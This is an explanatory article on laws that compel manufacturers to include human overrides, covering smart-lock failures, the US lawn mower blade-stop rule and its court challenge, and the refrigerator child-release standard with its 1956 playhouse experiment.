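# Legal Mandates for Human Override in AI Products

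## What a human override is, and why manufacturers leave it out

A human override is a way for a person to stop, reverse, replace or escape what an automated product is doing. Examples include the emergency stop button on a factory machine and the steering wheel of a car that can drive itself. Some manufacturers include overrides voluntarily, and governments have at times forced others to by law. But a law can require an override more easily than it can ensure that the override works, and the company that designs it is usually the one that did not want to include it.

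A simple example is a smart door lock, an electronic deadbolt that people open with a phone or a code. Google and the lock maker Yale developed one with a keypad and no keyhole, the Nest × Yale Lock. Google's *Learn about the Nest × Yale Lock before you buy* and *Troubleshoot Nest × Yale Lock locking or unlocking problems* let a buyer work out who can open the door when something goes wrong.

| What has gone wrong | Person inside | Person outside with a passcode | Person outside with only the app |
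|---|---|---|---|
| Home Wi-Fi is down | Yes | Yes, though a guest whose code works only at set hours may not get in | No |
| Lock's batteries are dead | Yes | Only after holding a 9-volt battery to the lock's terminals | No |
| Software update is running (a few minutes) | Yes | No | No |
| Bolt has jammed | Yes | No | No |

The inside column never changes because a person inside can move the bolt by hand with the thumb turn, a small handle on the inner face of the door. The keypad still works when Wi-Fi fails because the lock stores the passcodes.

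Other locks fail in worse ways. Android Authority's *I have a new smart home fear* (2026) describes a stay in a rented flat where the lock's motor lost its grip on the deadbolt. The code and the inside catch both stopped working. The owner took more than 24 hours to resolve the problem, and the guests got out only because they were on the ground floor.

The maker's server can fail too, or the maker can turn it off. In 2017 an automatic update disconnected hundreds of customers' LockState locks from the company's web service, so they couldn't be repaired remotely, according to Gizmodo's *Smart Locks Used by Airbnb Get Bricked by Software Update*. The lock group ASSA ABLOY shut down the app for its Kevo locks on November 14, 2025. In *What does the November 14th, 2025 Kevo app shutdown mean*, Kwikset told owners to make sure they had the physical key or the fob, since both would keep working.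 If a lock had no key, fob or keypad, the same kind of shutdown would leave its owner unable to unlock it.

### Kinds of override

"Override" covers several different things, and a rule that secures one of them may do nothing for the others.

- A stop control halts the machine. Halting helps only if the machine comes to rest in a safe state, the condition in which it does no further harm, and that is not always the condition with the power off. A lock without power has to be either bolted or open.
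- A manual release frees a person or a part from a powered or locked mechanism. The thumb turn is one. Another is the red cord that hangs from the rail of a garage door opener: pull it in a blackout and, as Komando (2026), in *The power went out. Does your smart garage door open?*, explains, you can lift the door by hand.
- In a takeover, a person assumes the task that the automation was doing, such as steering.
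- Review of an automated decision puts the decision in front of a human being who can change it, as when a lender's software rejects a loan application and the applicant gets an employee to look again.
- The choice to switch a feature off works in advance. The Nest × Yale Lock can bolt itself some seconds or minutes after someone unlocks it, but only if the owner has turned that setting on.
- Repair access means the parts, tools, software and information that let someone other than the maker fix or modify a product. It is the slowest override, and once a maker has lost interest in a product it may be the only one left.

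Many newer products are AI-mediated devices, meaning physical products whose behaviour or controls depend on an AI system, often through a network connection. *The Ultraloq Bolt Sense Smart Lock Uses Palm Vein and Facial Recognition* (MacRumors, 2026) describes a lock that identifies people by the shape of the face and by the veins under the skin of the palm. The palm scan is a useful fallback when the camera misreads a face, but neither scan works when the lock has no power. A lock can therefore offer five ways to open a door and still have no override, if all five depend on the same battery and processor.

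### Having a control and being able to use it

Human oversight is the broader duty to have people supervise an automated system, and an override is one way to carry it out. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when its risks call for it. That requires someone with the job, the training and the time. A thumb turn on a front door is an override that works without any of these, even though nobody monitors the door.

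*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human roles by what would happen if the person did nothing. A person is a gate if the system cannot act without their approval, and a switch if the system acts by default but they can interrupt it. The difference can be small in practice. A computer that waits for approval has a gate, while one that allows a few seconds for a veto before going ahead has a switch. Baum and Laux argue that real oversight requires a switch and a person who has prepared to use it. Someone who must approve every decision, and does so without looking, is necessary to the process but does not oversee it.

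A supervisor may also see the problem but have no means of acting on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that such poor design creates an illusion of control, since people have the responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

A control on the product also does not prove that a frightened or untrained person can use it. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, faced this problem with fire exits. OSHA (1973) advised that the latch on an exit door could have a knob, a handle or another simple release if its operation was "obvious even in darkness". The company Johns-Manville later asked about a security system that required people to press an electronic device before the panic bar, the push-bar across the door, would open it. People who knew the system could have done this on an ordinary day, but Hillenbrand (1981), replying for OSHA, called it a violation because employees in a smoke-filled room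 might not find the device and would be trapped. Pushing the bar had to open the door with no earlier step.

Smart locks have many releases that are hard to discover or use. According to Homebase's *Resident Lockout Troubleshooting*, when the service behind one brand of apartment lock goes down, tenants can often still get in by switching the phone to Airplane Mode and reopening the app, but few people would guess this. Google's *How to lock and unlock the Nest × Yale Lock* has the owner check that the batteries are dead, find a 9-volt battery, hold it in place, and enter the passcode.

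Knowing the procedure may not be enough either. In *Weekly Update 512*, Troy Hunt, an experienced technologist who runs the data-breach service Have I Been Pwned, describes getting home at 23:00 after 33 hours of travel to find the lock's batteries dead. The 9-volt procedure failed. Other doors took ordinary keys, but years without trouble had made the household complacent, and no key was within reach. A locksmith let him in.

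Nominal compliance means providing a control that meets the wording of a rule but that people cannot in practice find or use. For example, the Airplane Mode trick might well satisfy a rule requiring only that tenants be able to enter during an outage.

### Why a maker leaves it out

Cost is the obvious reason to leave out a manual override, but it cannot be the whole explanation. A hand-operated path to the bolt requires more metal and more testing, and Android Authority complains that the market is full of locks that scrimp on it. But one of the twelve locks in The Smart Home Hookup's *Ultimate Smart Lock Review 2026* (2026) costs $89 and has a keyhole as well as a keypad and palm, face and fingerprint readers, so more expensive locks could include a keyhole too.

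Styling may matter more than makers admit. The $129 Wyze lock in the same review also has a keyhole, but it is hidden, perhaps because people who buy a palm-reading lock do not want to see one.

Recurring revenue can also discourage manufacturers from including an override. Eight Sleep sells a bed system that heats and cools the sleeper with water, and each purchase requires a year's subscription, from $199, to software that sets the temperature automatically. The system has buttons for use without a phone, but *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea* reports that they need an internet connection. When Amazon's cloud service went down in October 2025, the beds stayed on their last active setting, and some overheated, according to MacTrast (2025). The company apologised and began work on a fix. This does not prove that Eight Sleep tied the buttons to the internet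 to protect its subscriptions, since a rushed engineer could have produced the same design. But a bed that worked fully offline would give its owner less reason to keep paying for the subscription.

Data and lock-in also give manufacturers reasons to leave out a human override. A brass key leaves no record, whereas Google advertises a ten-day history of who unlocked the door and when. Such records are useful to the owner, but they can also be valuable to the maker. As an example of lock-in, when ASSA ABLOY closed the Kevo app, it offered owners discounts on replacement locks from its own brands. It also disclaimed all liability for any service that UniKey, an unrelated company, might offer to keep the old locks connected.

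Manufacturers also leave overrides out for security reasons. Google points out that keys get lost and stolen, and a key cannot be revoked without changing the lock. A lock with no keyhole also cannot be picked. Similarly, the Nest × Yale Lock accepts a spoken command to lock but not to unlock, because a stranger could shout an unlock command. This risk is larger with remote overrides. KrebsOnSecurity reported that a tenant who examined the app for the Chirp smart lock found passwords stored in it that would have let an attacker lock or unlock any door using the system.

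Misuse and accidents are also reasons to leave out an override. Anyone within reach of a public stop button can press it for fun. Komando advises pulling a garage door's release cord only when the door is closed, because a door with a broken spring can slam down.

*Weekly Update 518* (Hunt, 2026) lists requirements for a replacement lock, including that it stay locked in a power cut and have a manual override for escaping a burning house. One door can do both if the override works only from the inside. An owner outside with a dead battery is a harder case, because the lock cannot easily tell the owner from a burglar.

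Unlike the other arguments, the argument from safer automation holds that the override itself would do harm. Baum and Laux give the example of automatic emergency braking, which happens too fast for a driver to correct. The driver can at most adjust its sensitivity beforehand, perhaps within limits set by law. Gaube and colleagues cite evidence that human overseers can add errors and biases of their own. Where the machine is right more often than the person, an easy override could lead to deaths, but the maker usually holds the data needed to check whether it is. Leaving out an override can also make a product both safer and cheaper, as with a lock without a keyhole, so a maker's motives are a poor guide for a regulator. A more useful question is whether the override could be built in a way that avoids the harm.

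### How law compels a product feature

A legislature can write the requirement into a statute. Komando notes that California has required a backup battery on new garage door openers since 2019. More often, the legislature empowers an agency to make a rule. For American consumer products, that agency is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and the process is slow. The U.S. Code's *Procedure for consumer product safety rules* requires the Commission to publish its proposed text, any alternatives, and a preliminary analysis of benefits and costs. The analysis must include those that can't be expressed in money and identify who would bear the costs.

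Engineers and manufacturers write technical standards together in private bodies. These standards are binding only when a statute, rule or contract adopts them. Congress adopted such standards for toys in *Consumer Product Safety* (2022), the U.S. Code chapter that governs the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

A recall covers products already in people's homes and can require the maker to repair them, replace them or refund the price. In a liability suit, which usually follows an injury, the victim argues that the design was defective because it lacked the control. The prospect of paying damages pushes other makers to add it, though no court has ordered them to. Court review often works against compulsion, because a manufacturer can ask judges to strike a rule down, and the Commission's rule falls unless substantial evidence supports its main findings. Some regimes use self-certification,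 in which the maker declares that its product complies and the regulator checks afterwards, while others use type approval, in which an authority must approve the model before anyone sells it.

Sometimes the law does not bind the manufacturer. OSHA's exit rule binds employers, and home building codes bind whoever builds or alters the house, so these rules affect a lock company only through its customers. Montana Department of Labor & Industry's *2021 IRC Means of Egress* (2024) presents a model home building code with a provision similar to OSHA's, requiring that people be able to open the exit door from inside without a key or special knowledge.

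Rules also differ in what they specify. A design standard names a part that the maker must fit. A performance standard sets a result that the product must achieve in a test and leaves the means to the maker. OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes* uses a design standard when it requires the door to an exit route to hang on side hinges, and a performance standard when it requires that employees be able to open the door from inside "without keys, tools, or special knowledge".

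American policy leans towards performance criteria. In *Circular A-119* (2020), the White House budget office, OMB, restates agencies' statutory duty to prefer them "when appropriate". Congress went further for consumer products in 1981, when it removed design and construction from the list of things a safety standard could cover, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code record. Under the U.S. Code (2013), a standard can contain only performance requirements and requirements for warnings or instructions, and each must be reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury. The Commission therefore cannot simply order a keyhole, but it could require that an owner with dead batteries be able to open the door within a set number of seconds.

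The difference between the two kinds of standard can be small. The Mercatus Center quotes a 1988 opinion, *Wood v. General Motors*, in which the court said that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring headlights. Mercatus replies that infrared might one day be the cheaper way to comply. The choice of standard matters a good deal for an override, because a manufacturer who resents the rule will use whatever freedom it leaves.

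Here, a rule goes against industry preference if it requires manufacturers to provide an override, or stop obstructing one, when most of them were not doing so voluntarily or fought the requirement in the rulemaking or in court. A rule that only requires what nearly every manufacturer already does does not count, however useful it may be. The evidence is what was on sale beforehand, the industry's voluntary standard, and the comments and lawsuits that the proposal drew. Manufacturers seldom all agree, so the test concerns most of the industry. A keyhole mandate, for example, would hurt Google and Yale but cost the maker of the $89 lock nothing. American consumer law has a rough version of the same test. The Commission must rely on a voluntary standard if it would adequately reduce the risk and manufacturers are likely to follow it, so a mandatory rule generally means that the industry's standard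 was too weak or that too few companies followed it.

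## Grounds for compelling a safety control: the lawn mower rule

Walk-behind power mowers sold in the United States have had to carry a dead-man's control since 1982. The person mowing holds down a bar or lever on the handle, and the blade must stop within three seconds of its release. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) imposed the requirement, and the makers' trade association, the Outdoor Power Equipment Institute (OPEI), went to court to stop it. The dispute left a long public record, so the mower is a good case for asking what could justify forcing a control on an industry that doesn't want one.

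The argument for a mandate needs five premises:

1. The harm is serious.
2. Firms will not prevent it unprompted.
3. The control works in ordinary use.
4. Its benefits exceed its cost.
5. Milder measures would fall short.

OPEI attacked the mower rule at nearly every one of these points, and in one or two places it was right.

### The harm

In its findings for the rule, CPSC estimated that mower blades injured about 77,000 people a year, including 7,300 finger amputations, 2,600 toe amputations and more than 11,000 fractures. It estimated the cost of these injuries at $253 million a year, excluding pain and disability. Consumers had about 40 million mowers in use, so there was one injury a year for every 520 mowers, or about one for every 65 over a mower's typical eight-year life.

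A large national total doesn't show that every hazard on the machine is bad enough to regulate. The statute allows a rule only where there is an "unreasonable risk". In *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard OPEI's challenge, applied that threshold by weighing the severity of the injury, adjusted for its likelihood, against the burden on makers and buyers. A grave enough injury can justify a rule even when it is very rare, as the same court had earlier said about swimming-pool slides, where the chance of paralysis was one in ten million.

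The Commission wanted mowers to pass a test in which someone pushes a dummy foot towards the blade, both at the rear of the machine and at the discharge chute, the opening that throws out cut grass. Its evidence for the chute test was one injury in a non-random sample of 36. The court found this insufficient and struck out the chute test, but kept the test at the rear, where both sides agreed that most foot injuries happened.

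One objection to this premise is that it is paternalistic, because the law has no business regulating risks that people choose. OPEI made a narrower version of this argument, saying that when owners remove their mowers' shields because the shields catch on bumps, the risk they have chosen can't be unreasonable. The judges replied that Congress meant foreseeable misuse to count. They accepted that the Commission could reasonably choose not to regulate sharp knives, because buyers know the danger and a blunt knife is useless. But nothing in the record suggested that mower owners understood their risk of injury as well.

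That reply works only where people misjudge the danger. An owner who knows the 1-in-520 figure and still wants the cheaper mower has a real complaint. The best answer is probably that other people push that mower too, including teenagers who had no say in buying it. The complaint does not apply to the refrigerator deaths, because the victims were children.

### Whether makers would have acted anyway

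The mower industry asked for regulation. On August 15, 1973, OPEI petitioned the Commission to start a rulemaking and to make the industry's own voluntary standard mandatory. CPSC (1974) reported that it had agreed to start the rulemaking but refused to adopt the industry standard. OPEI may have had good motives, but an industry that gets its own standard written into law also binds its cut-price rivals and makes a stricter rule less likely.

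The Commission instead chose Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, to prepare a draft, and put $66,745 towards the costs. Mower makers sat on the drafting committees. The Commission received the draft in 1975, published a proposal in 1977 and published the final rule in February 1979.

The voluntary standard already covered shields and a warning label, and nearly all makers met its shield-strength test. But the Commission expected virtually every mower to need a new handle control for the blade stop, which implies that hardly any already had one. OPEI fought the blade stop in the rulemaking and again in court. By the previous section's test, the blade-stop requirement went against industry preference.

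The same record offers support for relying on the market. At least two manufacturers were already selling mowers that met the three-second limit. The judges took this as proof that the technology worked, but it also means that buyers who wanted a safer mower could get one. When the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for federal agencies, tried out such mowers, almost all the users liked the safety features, so demand might have spread without a rule.

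The control had not spread far by 1979, in a market of 5.4 million mowers a year. Shoppers can see a higher price but not a 1-in-520 chance of injury, and where an insurer pays the hospital, they don't bear the full cost of an injury. Price competition was also strongest among the mowers whose price would rise most in percentage terms. The Commission expected the rule to add about 7% to the price of a self-propelled mower with a power restart, and about 30% to that of a petrol push mower with a pull cord. If only one maker of cheap push mowers had added the control, it would have lost sales to the others.

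### Whether the control works in ordinary use

The three-second limit was a compromise between safety and cost. In a test by the Commission's medical staff, five people took an average of 2.8 seconds to move from the handle to the blade at a casual pace and 1.8 seconds when they hurried. A Consumers Union study of 100 people recorded times between 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, so a quick person can reach the blade before it stops.

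John Hayward, a consumer advocate who also challenged the rule, wanted a limit of two seconds or less. OPEI wanted more than three, arguing that people shy away from a noisy machine and that a coasting blade does less damage. The court found no data to support OPEI's claims. It also allowed the Commission to consider that faster brakes cost more.

OPEI had stronger evidence for its engineering objection. A mower maker had tested 19 machines with five designs of brake-clutch, a mechanism that disconnects and stops the blade while the engine keeps running, and none worked for the full 250 hours. The clutch supplier blamed engines that ran slower than its clutches were built for. The General Services Administration then ran 50 mowers in ten places for four months without a clutch failure, and the court thought that this and the mowers already on sale were enough to answer the objection.

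A safety control can pass every test and still fail in use because the owner has disabled it. If a pull-cord engine stops whenever the operator lets go of the handle, the operator has to restart it by hand after clearing each stick from the lawn, and may disable the control to avoid the effort. The Commission foresaw this problem and required mowers with only a manual start to stop the blade without stopping the engine, which in practice meant a clutch.

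The court thought the worry reasonable and pointed to the seat-belt interlock. In the early 1970s the car-safety regulator gave manufacturers a temporary choice between automatic restraints, such as air bags, and an interlock that kept the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Most chose the interlock, and drivers hated it. In 1974 Congress barred the regulator from requiring interlocks, or buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds. A 1976 survey reported that a high percentage of drivers had defeated the interlock.

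The safety case for the seat belt interlock was stronger than the case for the mower control, because car crashes kill far more people than mowers do and seat belts work well. But the interlock required every driver to buckle up before starting the car, even to move it a few yards up the drive. A mower's handle bar is much less annoying because the operator is already holding the handle.

Congress also softened the mower rule in the 1981 budget act, before the blade-stop requirement had taken effect. According to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers*, a pull-cord mower may now stop the blade by stopping the engine if either the starter is within 24 inches of the top of the handle, so the operator can restart the engine from behind the machine, or a foot shield runs all the way around the housing. Congress kept the three-second limit for stopping the blade. According to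 LSU AgCenter's *Lawnmower Safety Standards*, letting go stops both the engine and the blade on cheaper mowers, while more expensive ones have a blade clutch.

The risk compensation objection applies even if nobody tampers with the control. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had cancelled out the benefit of compulsory car safety features by driving less carefully. A mower owner who trusts the brake might likewise reach for a clogged chute too soon. The Commission warned against such complacency in its findings and gave it as a reason for keeping a warning label.

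The best evidence on the mower rule suggests that any compensation by users was too small to cancel the safety gain. *Labeling and performance standards for product safety* (1996), a statistical study of the rule, found that the blade stop reduced injuries, which would not have happened if users had compensated fully. The evidence on bicycle safety rules is similar. *Consumer Product Safety Regulation in the United States and the United Kingdom* (Magat and Moore, 1996) used monthly injury rates to study these rules and found that accidents per bicycle in use fell in both countries.

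The raw injury counts are much harder to interpret. CPSC's 1979 figures, which put blade contact at 64% of walk-behind mower injuries, imply about 120,000 injuries a year from all causes. CPSC's *Lawn Mower Safety* gives 37,000 hospital-treated injuries for 1986, four years after the rule took effect. The two figures may not count the same thing, so the apparent drop may be misleading. An estimate for 1972–73 put emergency-room injuries from all power mowers and garden tractors at only 60,500.

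The count barely changed after 1986. CPSC's *Power Lawn Mowers* reports an average of 35,000 emergency-room cases a year from walk-behind mowers in 2013–15. A further drop would have been natural, since most mowers from before the rule should have worn out by then, but there were also more households with lawns to mow.

Other figures are less favorable to the rule, but they include riding mowers, which it doesn't cover. According to *Pediatric lawn mower-related injuries and contributing factors for bystander injuries*, the rate of mower injuries among children has hardly changed in 40 years. A dead-man's control mainly protects the person holding it, and does little for a toddler behind a riding mower. A more troubling finding comes from a Johns Hopkins study reported in Insurance Journal's *Lawnmower Injuries Remain Source of Serious Injury and High Costs* (2018), which suggests that most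 injured teenagers and adults had put their hands into the mower to clear debris. The blade stop should prevent that accident. The data don't record the type of mower, though, so some may have been using riding mowers. Others may have disabled the control or reached in before the blade stopped.

### What it cost and what it saved

The Commission expected the rule to add $35 to the price of an average mower, or $4.40 for each of the eight years the mower would last. The 77,000 injuries cost $253 million, or about $3,300 each. With a 1-in-520 chance of injury, the expected injury cost was $6.35 per mower per year. The Commission thought the rule would remove 83% of that cost, or $5.30, so the owner of a complying mower would save a net 90 cents a year.

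OPEI replied that only an eighth of the nation's mowers would be new after one year, so the saving would be about 70 cents per mower against a cost of $4.40. The court found that OPEI had mistakenly spread the savings over all mowers while counting the cost only for buyers of new ones, who would get the full $5.30 saving.

The margin is still thin. The $35 cost comes up front and the savings are spread over eight years, so on these figures the rule loses money if future savings are discounted by more than about 5% a year. The Commission's estimates also look different when the blade stop and the foot shields are considered separately.

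| Yearly estimate | Blade stop | Foot shields and related tests | Whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries prevented or reduced | 46,500 | 13,000 | about 60,000 |
| Added price per mower | $31 | $4 | $35 |
| Cost to all buyers | $167 million | $22 million | $189 million |
| Injury costs saved | $165 million | $46 million | $211 million |
| Balance | −$2 million | +$24 million | +$22 million |

The shields' benefits justified the rule as a whole. By the Commission's own estimates, the blade stop, which is the actual override, cost $2 million a year more than it saved. Those estimates leave out pain and suffering. The shortfall comes to about $43 for each of the 46,500 injuries, which include some 6,800 finger amputations, so almost any value for pain would close it. Hayward wanted the Commission to put a dollar figure on pain and suffering, but the court declined to decide whether the law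 required one because the rule as a whole was justified without it.

The 1981 change greatly improved the rule's balance of costs and benefits by letting makers omit the clutch, which was the expensive part. The Commission's component prices for a handle control, a restart control and a brake total $10.50 to $12.50, compared with $32.50 for a pull-cord mower with a brake-clutch. If the average were $15 once makers had also moved the starter cord, the blade stop would cost buyers about $81 million a year and would pay for itself even if owners disabled the control on half of all mowers. On cost alone, Congress probably had the stronger argument.

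The table doesn't include lost innovation. OPEI argued that the blade-stop requirement was really a design standard, which would freeze the mower in its existing form. It wanted the rule to allow other approaches, such as a blade nobody can reach or one that does no harm when touched. The court disagreed because makers could stop the engine, use any of several types of brake-clutch, or invent something else. A standard can still be a performance standard even if it leaves few practical choices.

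The Commission had considered the alternatives but found no test it trusted. Consumers Union had suggested pushing a wooden dowel wrapped in vinyl into the blade and passing the mower if the vinyl survived. Someone else proposed using chicken legs. None of the proposed tests showed what would happen to a human hand. Developing proper tests would have taken the Commission about five staff-years and $500,000, and injuries would have continued in the meantime. The Commission did leave room for new designs by exempting mowers that cut with flexible line instead of a rigid blade and promising priority to any alternative the industry could prove. OPEI paid for the research and petitioned for an amendment in September 1979.

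Even the libertarian Cato Institute's *Why Regulate Consumer Product Safety* judged the costs that the Commission can impose to be, for the most part, relatively minor. It reasoned that a company can always sue over an excessive demand and that the Commission has not done well in court.

### Whether something milder would have been enough

A warning is the mildest measure, and makers were already using it. The Commission's label had to show a blade cutting into a finger, above or beside the words "DANGER, KEEP HANDS and FEET AWAY". The court upheld the label, partly because the Commission had tested the design on people and partly because it cost almost nothing. The 1996 study found that the label had no measurable effect on injuries. Mower owners presumably already knew that blades cut, and needed a blade that stopped before they could touch it.

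The next stronger option was the industry's voluntary standard. It had some value, but it didn't require shields on every mower, and the Commission's findings imply that few mowers had any blade control. The *Consumer Product Safety Act* now requires the Commission to defer to adequate voluntary standards, so today it would have to justify rejecting this one. It could reject OPEI's standard more easily in 1973.

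The Commission had rejected the third option, engine-stop with a manual restart, as unworkable or less effective. Congress then wrote this milder measure into the rule. The 1996 study can't show whether the Commission was right, because the stricter version never took effect.

### Dropping a rule

An agency that has made this case can later change its mind. The leading American decision on such reversals is the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. After the interlock, the Transportation Department had ordered carmakers to fit passive restraints, which protect occupants without any action on their part, and let each maker choose between air bags and automatic belts. It expected air bags in about 60% of new cars. By 1981 the makers planned automatic belts for about 99% of them, mostly of a kind that an owner could unhook once and leave unhooked.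 The regulator repealed the requirement, reasoning that such belts might bring little benefit.

The Court held the repeal unlawful. If detachable belts were the problem, the regulator should have considered requiring air bags, and it gave no reason for not doing so. Five justices also thought it had dismissed the belts too quickly, because an automatic belt protects its owner until someone makes the effort to detach it. A regulator therefore doesn't automatically have grounds to abandon a rule when a manufacturer complies in the least useful way permitted.

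Table saws show how much easier it is to drop a proposal. SawStop sells a saw with a system, invented in 1999, that senses contact with flesh and stops the blade. The case for requiring it rests on the same five premises, although it isn't strictly an override because the person does nothing. According to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, the Commission opened a rulemaking in October 2011 and proposed a performance standard in May 2017. In the proposed test, a probe standing in for a finger would move towards the spinning blade at one metre per second, and the saw could cut it no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. The Commission issued a revised proposal in November 2023.

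Opponents of the table saw rule focused on cost and competition. SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), from the federal office that represents small businesses, called the analysis of the effect on small firms deficient for the second time. SawStop also held patents on the technology, which made the rule appear to favor one company, although in 2024 it offered to let anyone use a key patent if the rule took effect. Mower makers in 1979, by contrast, could buy clutches from several suppliers.

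The Commission announced in August 2025 that it was abandoning the proposal and formally withdrew it on September 29. The notice gives little reason beyond stating that the Commission no longer intends to issue a final rule. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* adds general complaints about unnecessary costs, consumer choice, competition and innovation. Consumer advocates quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws* called the decision "politics and cruelty" and predicted more amputations. *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"*, a note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, places the withdrawal in a period when a court fight over the removal of commissioners had left the agency's priorities unsettled.

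*State Farm* is of limited help to the advocates because the Commission never adopted the saw rule, and courts give agencies more leeway to abandon a proposal than to repeal a final rule. A future Commission that wants a saw rule must start with a new proposal.

The mower rule is still in force. Six days before the saw withdrawal, the agency published a Federal Register notice about the records mower makers must keep to certify their machines. The agency also enforces the blade stop, at least on a small scale. CPSC's *DR Power Equipment Recalls Lawn Mowers Due to Risk of Serious Injury* covers about 320 walk-behind mowers with 30-inch decks, whose blades could run without the control or keep running after the operator let go. However, the rule applies only to consumer products, which gives makers a reason to label a mower commercial.

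## Designing a release that works: refrigerators and car trunks

The mower rule protects an adult who stands at the handle and has used the machine before. Refrigerators and car trunks were a harder design problem, because the person who needed the release was often a small child who was shut in the dark and had never seen it. Engineers can't test a door against a legal requirement that a trapped child be able to get out unless they know what trapped children do and how hard they push.

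### The playhouse experiment

Older American refrigerators latched automatically when the door closed, and a child inside could not open them. Congress asked manufacturers to fit inside releases, held several hearings, and then passed the *Refrigerator Safety Act* (1956). The Act made it a crime to ship a new household refrigerator between states unless it had a device for opening the door from inside. The Secretary of Commerce had a year to write the standard, and manufacturers had a year and 90 days after that to comply.

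The National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, had already been working on the details with the manufacturers' trade association. They agreed on nearly everything except how hard a child can push. Late in 1955 the Bureau had about 60 nursery-school children push as hard as they could against the door of a box decorated as a Santa Claus chimney, and rewarded them for effort. Many could not push with more than 10 pounds of force, and the Bureau thought it would be difficult to build a refrigerator door that opened with so little. A House subcommittee asked for a second study that more closely resembled real entrapment, and the trade association contributed $15,000 towards it.

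The National Bureau of Standards' *A Study of Child Behavior in Relation to Safety Release Devices*, dated October 1956, describes an experiment in which staff built a plywood playhouse with a compartment 40 inches high, 25 wide and 18 deep, about the size of a refrigerator with its shelves out. A Donald Duck cartoon played on a small screen set into a side wall, so a child had to climb in to see it. Once the child was absorbed, an observer hidden behind the playhouse shut the door, the cartoon stopped and the compartment went dark. The observer watched through an infrared viewer while a fan kept the air fresh, and the parents waited in another room. The staff set three minutes as the longest they would let a child cry, and no child cried that long.

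They tested 201 children between 21 and 71 months old, with nearly equal numbers of boys and girls. Manufacturers supplied three of the releases and the Bureau made the rest. The table shows how many children were tested on each of the four main designs and how many got out.

| Age in months | Hook latch, 18-pound push on the door | Magnetic latch, 12-pound push on the door | Glowing ring, 5- to 6-pound push on the ring | Glowing doorknob, turn, push or pull |
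|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 2 of 8 |
| 31–41 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 9 | 5 of 12 |
| 42–54 | 3 of 13 | 8 of 11 | 2 of 9 | 11 of 11 |
| 55–71 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 16 | 16 of 19 |
| All | 9 of 31 | 21 of 32 | 7 of 41 | 34 of 50 |

The ring came from a manufacturer and needed less force than either push door, but it did worst. The manufacturer's name glowed clearly in the dark, but the word "push" in the middle did not. Children pulled on the ring, which did nothing. When the Bureau fitted the same latch with a knob that responded to almost anything a child might do with it, the success rate rose from 17% to 68%.

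The hook latch had a different fault. Unlike the magnet, which released all at once, it released in two stages, so a child who banged on the door could open it a fraction of an inch before it snapped shut again. Small children mostly bang and slap, which produces plenty of force, but for too short a time.

Some children went straight to the door and worked at it. Others knocked on the wrong wall, called for parents they knew could not hear them, or sat quietly waiting for the cartoon to come back, in a few cases for as long as 15 minutes. The staff rated 69 children as calm and 78 as very upset or panicky. A release that requires the child to do something would not have helped the 20 who cried the whole time and made no physical effort to get out, 13 of whom were two-year-olds.

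To measure how hard children could push, the Bureau shut 31 of them in an enclosure they couldn't open, with a gauge connected to its movable floor. Each child's strongest push measured between 0 and 29 pounds. In the Bureau's table, 17 of the 31 never reached 15 pounds, including 12 of the 15 two- and three-year-olds. The readings are rough, and because they include pushes in every direction, the force on the door itself was often lower.

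The sample was also unusual because most of the children belonged to staff at the Bureau and a neighbouring laboratory, and their parents had far more schooling than average. According to the abstract of the version published in 1958 (reproduced in Bertram, *Research ethics*, 2008), children whose parents had less education escaped more often. The results may therefore understate what other children could do, though a real refrigerator has no fan and no adult waiting to open the door.

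Bertram doubts that a university ethics committee would approve the experiment now. The Bureau worried that it might cause harm, but relied on a child psychiatrist's opinion that a short time in a small, dark place would not. Anyone writing a similar rule today would probably have to rely on gentler tests.

### From behaviour to a number

The resulting standard has applied to household refrigerators since October 30, 1958, and appears in the federal rulebook as CPSC's *Standard for Devices to Permit the Opening of Household Refrigerator Doors* (1973). A manufacturer can comply in any of three ways:

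- The door opens at a push of no more than 15 pounds anywhere along the inside of its latch edge.
- The door has a knob, similar in size and shape to an ordinary doorknob, that releases it at a twist of no more than 5 inch-pounds in either direction.
- The latch drops to 15 pounds automatically whenever there is a space inside large enough for a child, for example after someone takes out the shelves.

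These requirements form a performance standard in the sense used earlier, although the knob option comes close to specifying a part. The standard defines "opened" to mean that the child needs little or no further effort, which rules out a door that starts to open and then snaps back. The release must still work after 300,000 openings, about 55 a day for 15 years, and after spills, cleaning and defrosting. It must work with the power on or off, which also matters for electrically operated car doors.

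To test compliance, a technician presses a force gauge against the door at three points near the latch edge and reads the dial, so two laboratories should get the same answer. The test doesn't involve children because the Bureau had already run tests with them in 1956, and those results could be used for every later model.

The 15-pound limit may have been too high. It is more than most of the younger children exerted in any direction, and it lies halfway between the force needed to open the magnet, which freed two-thirds of the children, and the force needed to open the hook, which freed fewer than a third. The knob limit matched the evidence better, since the knob in the playhouse had needed at most 4.2 inch-pounds. Manufacturers could set the force below 15 pounds, however, and according to CPSC, most complied with a magnetic latch.

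The magnet made the rule easy to comply with. It holds the door shut during ordinary use, as the old latch did, but a child inside can push the door open without having to find a separate release. The standard also requires that the release not make the refrigerator worse at preserving food, which protects the manufacturer's main interest.

### Whether fewer children died

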